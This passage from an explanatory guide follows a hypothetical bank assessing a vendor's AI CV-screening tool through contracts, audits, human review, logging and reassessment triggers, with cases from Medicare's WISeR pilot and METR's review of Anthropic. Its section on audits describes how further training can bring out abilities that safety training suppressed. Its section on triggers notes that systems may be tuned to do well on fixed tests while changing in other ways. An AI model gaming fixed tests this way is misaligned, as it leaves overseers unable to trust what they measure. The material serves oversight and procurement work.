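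Cox also pointed out that people cannot rate the severity of uncertain consequences objectively. In the Canadian benefits assessment, for example, Employment and Social Development Canada reported that its model was right about 90% of the time when it identified claims with no change in benefits. The department wrote that, in the worst case, the model would wrongly put someone who was owed a higher benefit in that group. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", but a claimant who missed out on the money might have rated it higher.

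Assessors may do no better without a matrix. Unaided judgement is also inconsistent, and a written score at least lets a colleague see which assumption to challenge. But a bank that has good figures for likelihood and loss should multiply them instead of converting them into bands.

The bank's weighted score avoids some of these problems but has others. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be untrue, and somebody had to choose the weights. The difference between 3.05 and 3.09 is meaningless. The bank can check whether other reasonable choices would change its decision. For example, equal weights would give a range of 2.4 to 3.2 after the local test, so the product would still pass.

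A weighted average can also hide an unacceptable fault. A product rated 5, the worst possible rating, for group error and 1 for everything else would score only 2.2, so the bank would approve it despite the discrimination. The bank should therefore set a maximum rating for group error and reject any product that exceeds it, regardless of the total score.

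## Closing the gaps that matter and reassessing over time

If a missing fact could change the decision, a deployer can get the fact or a promise about it by contract, rely on an independent assessor, add a compensating control, narrow its use of the product, or decline to buy it.

A contract costs little and can cover future changes, but a vendor can't supply facts it doesn't know. An assessor is useful when the vendor will show its evidence to a professional under a confidentiality agreement but not to every customer. A compensating control needs little help from the vendor, but it takes staff time for as long as the product is in use. Narrowing the use is often the quickest choice. If the hypothetical bank has no evidence of how the product handles Polish CVs, its recruiters can read those themselves and use the product for the rest. Declining the product makes sense when a serious fault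 would be hard to notice, or when the controls would take up most of the time the product saves.

### Terms a small buyer can get

A vendor can most easily promise what it controls. It writes the system prompt, so it can agree to give notice before changing the prompt. It cannot keep a model running after the developer retires it, and it probably had to accept the developer's standard terms. The table's last column is an estimate based on who controls each item, not on data about signed contracts.

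| Term | What the bank should ask for | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | A named snapshot, and no changes to the prompt or filters without notice | Good, if the developer offers fixed snapshots |
| Notice of changes | At least 30 days, with time to test the new version first | Good for the vendor's own changes, weaker for the developer's |
| Permission to test | Written permission to run test CVs, keep the results and show them to auditors | Good for the vendor's product |
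| Incident notice | Prompt notice of any fault that changed scores, including at other customers | Fair, since many standard clauses cover only outages and data breaches |
| Developer's documents | Copies of whatever the vendor holds and may share | Partial, because the developer may insist on confidentiality |
| Exit | The right to leave without penalty if the product fails a retest, and deletion of all CVs | Good, if the contract is short |

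How long a vendor can keep its promise of a fixed snapshot depends partly on where it buys the model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Bedrock offered one of Cohere's models for 11 months after Cohere retired it. Developers can give short notice before they retire a model. Anthropic's documentation in 2025 promised customers at least 60 days, so a vendor that bought directly from Anthropic could hardly promise the bank more.

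A vendor's ability to permit testing can be limited in a similar way. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms, and a vendor that uses such a host cannot waive those terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or research, but one condition they suggest is non-commercial intent, which might exclude a bank testing a product it wants to buy.

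An EU bank has more leverage than most small buyers. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for IT services to cover the location of data, help with incidents, the return of data and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include audit rights and an exit plan. Recruitment probably isn't such a function, so the bank can insist on the basic terms but has to negotiate for audit rights and an exit plan. The law aims to keep financial services running and does not require any promise about bias.

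The EU's model clauses for public buyers provide wording for some of the missing terms. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns many of the AI Act's requirements into contractual duties, such as supplying technical documentation, keeping logs, helping to explain individual decisions and submitting to audits. A lighter version covers other systems. A private bank can copy these clauses, which could bind its vendor before the Act's duties for recruitment tools begin. The clauses don't cover price or liability, and the bank would need to add its own terms on snapshots and prompt changes.

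A term is easiest to enforce if it contains a number and somebody measures it. In WISeR, the Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments, the vendor Genzeon was supposed to issue an initial decision within three days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that in February 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and replied that it had resolved most of the causes.

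The pilot's terms on quality look weaker. EFF, the digital rights group that obtained the records, found that a low quality score reduces a company's payment rate by only 5–10%, while the company earns money from requests it denies. A government agency accepted this arrangement, so the bank should not expect to negotiate large penalties for inaccurate scores. The right to leave after a failed test is more realistic and probably more valuable.

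### What a certificate covers

Vendors often answer questions about a model with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI. Auditors check that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own procedures. They do not measure how well a particular model performs. A vendor could keep its certificate even if bias testing found a gap in the model's results between men and women, provided it had followed a good testing procedure and recorded its reasons for accepting the gap.

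A security report covers how a company protects its systems and data. In the most common kind, SOC 2, accountants examine the company's controls for security and, if it chooses, for matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of these controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The bank should ask for a Type 2 report because it is good evidence of how the vendor protects CVs, although it would not reveal that the product marks down applicants with career breaks.

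A model audit examines behaviour. New York City has required one for some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each ethnic group and sex, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. If the product shortlists 22.5% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a very poor result as long as the result is published. The auditor may also use data from other employers, in which case the result may be a poor guide to how the tool treats this employer's applicants.

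Neither the certificate nor the security report gives the bank a reason to lower its rating for group error. Both are still worth having, because a vendor with orderly procedures is more likely to give notice of changes and to find out what went wrong.

### How much access an auditor needs

An audit's value also depends on what the auditor could see. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with only black-box access learns little beyond the cases it tried. It may miss a failure that only unusual inputs trigger, and it struggles to tell which component caused a failure it does find.

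White-box access lets an auditor calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further, which sometimes brings out abilities that the developer's safety training had suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data, internal test results and details of deployment. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things.

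One serious objection from developers is that their weights are extremely valuable, and each outsider with access adds to the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses through a restricted interface, or work on the developer's premises under legal penalties for disclosure, as auditors do in other industries. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since people can remember what they see.

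The other objection is cost, since somebody has to build the interface, answer the auditor's questions and pay people with rare skills. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for rare and severe failures, where missing one could do enormous damage. The cost is harder to justify when the bank mainly wants to measure a gap between groups, because that measurement depends more on good test CVs than on access to the weights.

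### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a recent example from outside recruitment, illustrates what outsiders gain from deep access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to deal with dangerous abilities.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. This was mostly what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Answering a fairly narrow question took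 more than half a year of one person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR was also able to compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the version METR read as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was not false, but it would have led readers to imagine a wider margin below two.

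In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible because details of how a company accelerates its research would help competitors do the same.

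Some of the remaining figures differ. Using Anthropic's version of a broad index of model abilities, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Readers can see that the estimate is uncertain, but they can't see the redacted evidence that might justify settling on about two.

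METR had an important protection in being able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR had less access and less control in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

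Some evidence suggests that METR does not simply endorse what it reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to a different report justified on balance and accurately marked. An assessor with a mixed record is more credible than one that always reaches the same verdict, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

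If the bank's vendor offers an audit report, the bank should ask what the auditor could see, which version it tested, who paid, who could edit the text, and whether the auditor was free to mention any deletions. The bank should not count an assessment like METR's as evidence about a recruitment tool, because a model that poses little risk of catastrophe could still score CVs unfairly.

### When human review fails

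Without a reliable audit, the bank can add its own controls. The most common is to have a person check the output, but people often agree with a computer when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

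Expertise helps, but far less than a manager might hope. Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing a CV is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, recruiters will catch a smaller share of a product's errors as the product improves.

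Review is more likely to work if recruiters form their own view before they see the score, have enough time, and can change the outcome without having to justify it to a sceptical manager. If the bank gives recruiters only low-scoring CVs, they know the product's verdict on every one, even if the scores are hidden. The bank can prevent this by mixing in some high-scoring CVs that other recruiters have already judged to be qualified. It can also test the review by counting how many of these CVs recruiters reject, because each rejection is a known mistake.

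Suppose the bank mixes in 50 such CVs and recruiters accept 40 of them. (These figures, and the others for the bank below, are invented.) The measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If 120 qualified applicants a year score below the cut-off, an 80% catch rate would leave about 24 wrongly rejected, and a 67% rate about 40.

### Limiting what the product can do

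An output limit works even when nobody is paying attention. The bank could stop the product from sending rejections, hide its written reasons from recruiters, or block any score for a CV that the software could not read properly. It could also let a high score move an applicant forward but require a person to make every rejection.

Medicare uses that last limit. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* explains that Texas doctors who ask for approval under WISeR will not receive a denial directly from the vendor's software, because a clinician with relevant expertise must review it first. This prevents fully automatic denials, but preventing wrong ones depends on the clinician, so the bank would need a record of what its reviewers do.

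### What the WISeR figures reveal

Logging lets a deployer find out whether its other controls work, though it does not correct individual decisions. For each application, the bank should record the model version, the score, the recruiter's decision, whether the recruiter had seen the score, how long the review took, and the reason for any disagreement. The bank can use these records to calculate how often recruiters decide against the score.

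For example, in Texas, where Cohere Health is the WISeR vendor, human review raised the approval rate from 62% to 84%. Healthcare Dive traces these figures to EFF's March 2026 lawsuit, which took them from a Washington Post article. They therefore predate EFF's October release of more than 800 pages of records, which *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* describes (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026).

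Of every 1,000 requests, 620 were approved at first, and reviewers then approved 220 (58%) of the other 380. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the initial 62% as approvals on the first submission, so some of the 220 may have lacked a document at first rather than been misjudged by the software. If reviewers recorded why they disagreed with the software, CMS could distinguish missing paperwork from bad judgement.

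These figures don't show two other kinds of mistake. If no one rechecked the 620 early approvals, nobody knows how many were wrong. The 160 requests that reviewers did not approve could also include mistakes, if reviewers deferred to the software. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF has asked whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software, while CMS maintains that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Records of how long each review took, and a second opinion on a random sample, would help to settle this.

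Reviewers should also have no financial interest in the decision. In Texas, physicians at Cohere Health do the review, and the pilot pays vendors partly for requests they deny. A vendor loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal, which reduces the incentive to deny requests but does not help patients who never appeal. The bank's recruiters should work for the bank, and neither they nor the vendor should earn more when the product rejects more people.

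Even a complete record of decisions can mislead if it does not show what made them. About a month before the pilot began, the Ohio vendor Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. An analyst who saw only the outcomes might have attributed those approvals to a lenient AI system, when no AI was making the decisions. The records also show differences between vendors that an average for the whole pilot would hide. According to EFF, two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

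CMS's letters to the vendors show that it noticed late decisions, blank letters and odd patterns of denial within weeks, because it was collecting complaints and reports. As Hanson points out, CMS's letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. The public had to wait for a lawsuit, but the bank can have its own records from the first day if the contract requires the vendor to supply them in a usable form.

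### When to reassess

The bank's evidence will go out of date, sometimes without anyone telling it. Laws and codes often require a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change but rarely define one in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's results on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, when it refuses noticeably more or fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The developer would have to evaluate the model again in full.
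- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit. The developer would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes a part of the system around the model, such as the prompt, filters, retrieved documents or tools. It would have to disclose the change within a fixed period.

The triggers were designed for regulating developers, and their thresholds are only illustrations, but a deployer can adapt them. For the bank, a new model would be a capability trigger and would require repeating the local tests of accuracy and bias. The weekly run of 500 test CVs supplies the drift trigger, and the vendor's contractual notices supply the component trigger. These last two complement each other because the drift test can catch a change that the vendor forgot to announce, and a notice can alert the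 bank to a change that affects only CVs unlike those in the test.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies may learn to do well on a fixed set of tests while their models change in other ways. They suggest replacing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it. The vendor receives the bank's test CVs each time the bank runs its test, so the bank should replace some of them every few months and keep the rest for comparison.

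All three triggers concern the system, so the bank needs a fourth for changes in its own work, such as a new type of job or a higher cut-off.

### A register with expiry dates

An evidence register lists the claims that a decision depends on, with the support for each and a date after which the deployer stops relying on it. The date guards against changes that no trigger catches. It should be early for facts that can change without notice, and can be later for facts that a contract fixes. The bank's register might include these entries.

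| Claim | Evidence | Grade | Expires after | Check sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious gap between groups | Local test with paired CVs and real applicants | Confirmed by the deployer | 12 months | The model or prompt changes, or the drift test raises an alarm |
| Few qualified applicants score below the cut-off | CVs that recruiters rated without seeing scores | Confirmed by the deployer | 12 months | The bank changes the cut-off or adds a type of job |
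| The product uses the agreed snapshot | Contract and logged identifiers | Asserted | 1 month | An identifier changes |
| Recruiters catch most wrong low scores | Qualified CVs mixed into the low-scoring pile | Confirmed by the deployer | 3 months | New recruiters join or the workload rises |
| The vendor deletes CVs on time | Contract | Asserted | 12 months | The vendor adds a subcontractor |
| The training data suit the bank's applicants | None | Unknown | Review at renewal | The developer publishes more |

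When an entry expires, the bank should treat the fact as unknown again and recalculate the risk score. Otherwise a busy manager can ignore the expiry date.

### The bank's decision

After its local test, the bank rated group error 2, which brought the product's score below the approval limit of 3.5. The vendor has since agreed to name its snapshot, give 30 days' notice of changes and supply logs. The bank has lowered its rating for version control from 4 only to 3, because it still cannot prove which model is answering. The score is now between 2.25 and 2.85, depending on the training data, which is still unknown.

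The bank then checks whether the product is still worth buying with the bank's controls in place. Reading all 12,000 CVs for five minutes each takes recruiters 1,000 hours a year. If 7,000 score above the cut-off and recruiters read only those, the work takes 583 hours. But the bank has decided that only a person may reject an applicant, so recruiters will also spend two minutes on each of the other 5,000 CVs and on each of 500 high-scoring CVs mixed in with them. This adds 183 hours, so the saving falls from 417 hours to about 234. The bank should buy the product only if it costs less than those hours are worth.

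It does, so the bank approves the product for 12 months, on these conditions:

- It may use the product only for branch and office jobs, which its tests covered. Recruiters read all other applications, and any CV that the software cannot read properly.
- Recruiters do not see a score until they have recorded their own view, and the bank does not use the product's written reasons in letters to applicants.
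- If the drift test raises an alarm that persists, or recruiters catch fewer than 80% of the qualified CVs mixed into the low-scoring pile, they give every CV a full reading until the bank has found the cause.
- If a repeat test finds a clear gap between groups, the bank stops using the product, and the contract lets it leave without penalty.

If the bank does not repeat the bias test within the year, group error becomes unknown again and the score's range widens to 1.95 to 3.75. The upper end is above the limit, so the approval lapses and recruiters go back to reading all 12,000 CVs.
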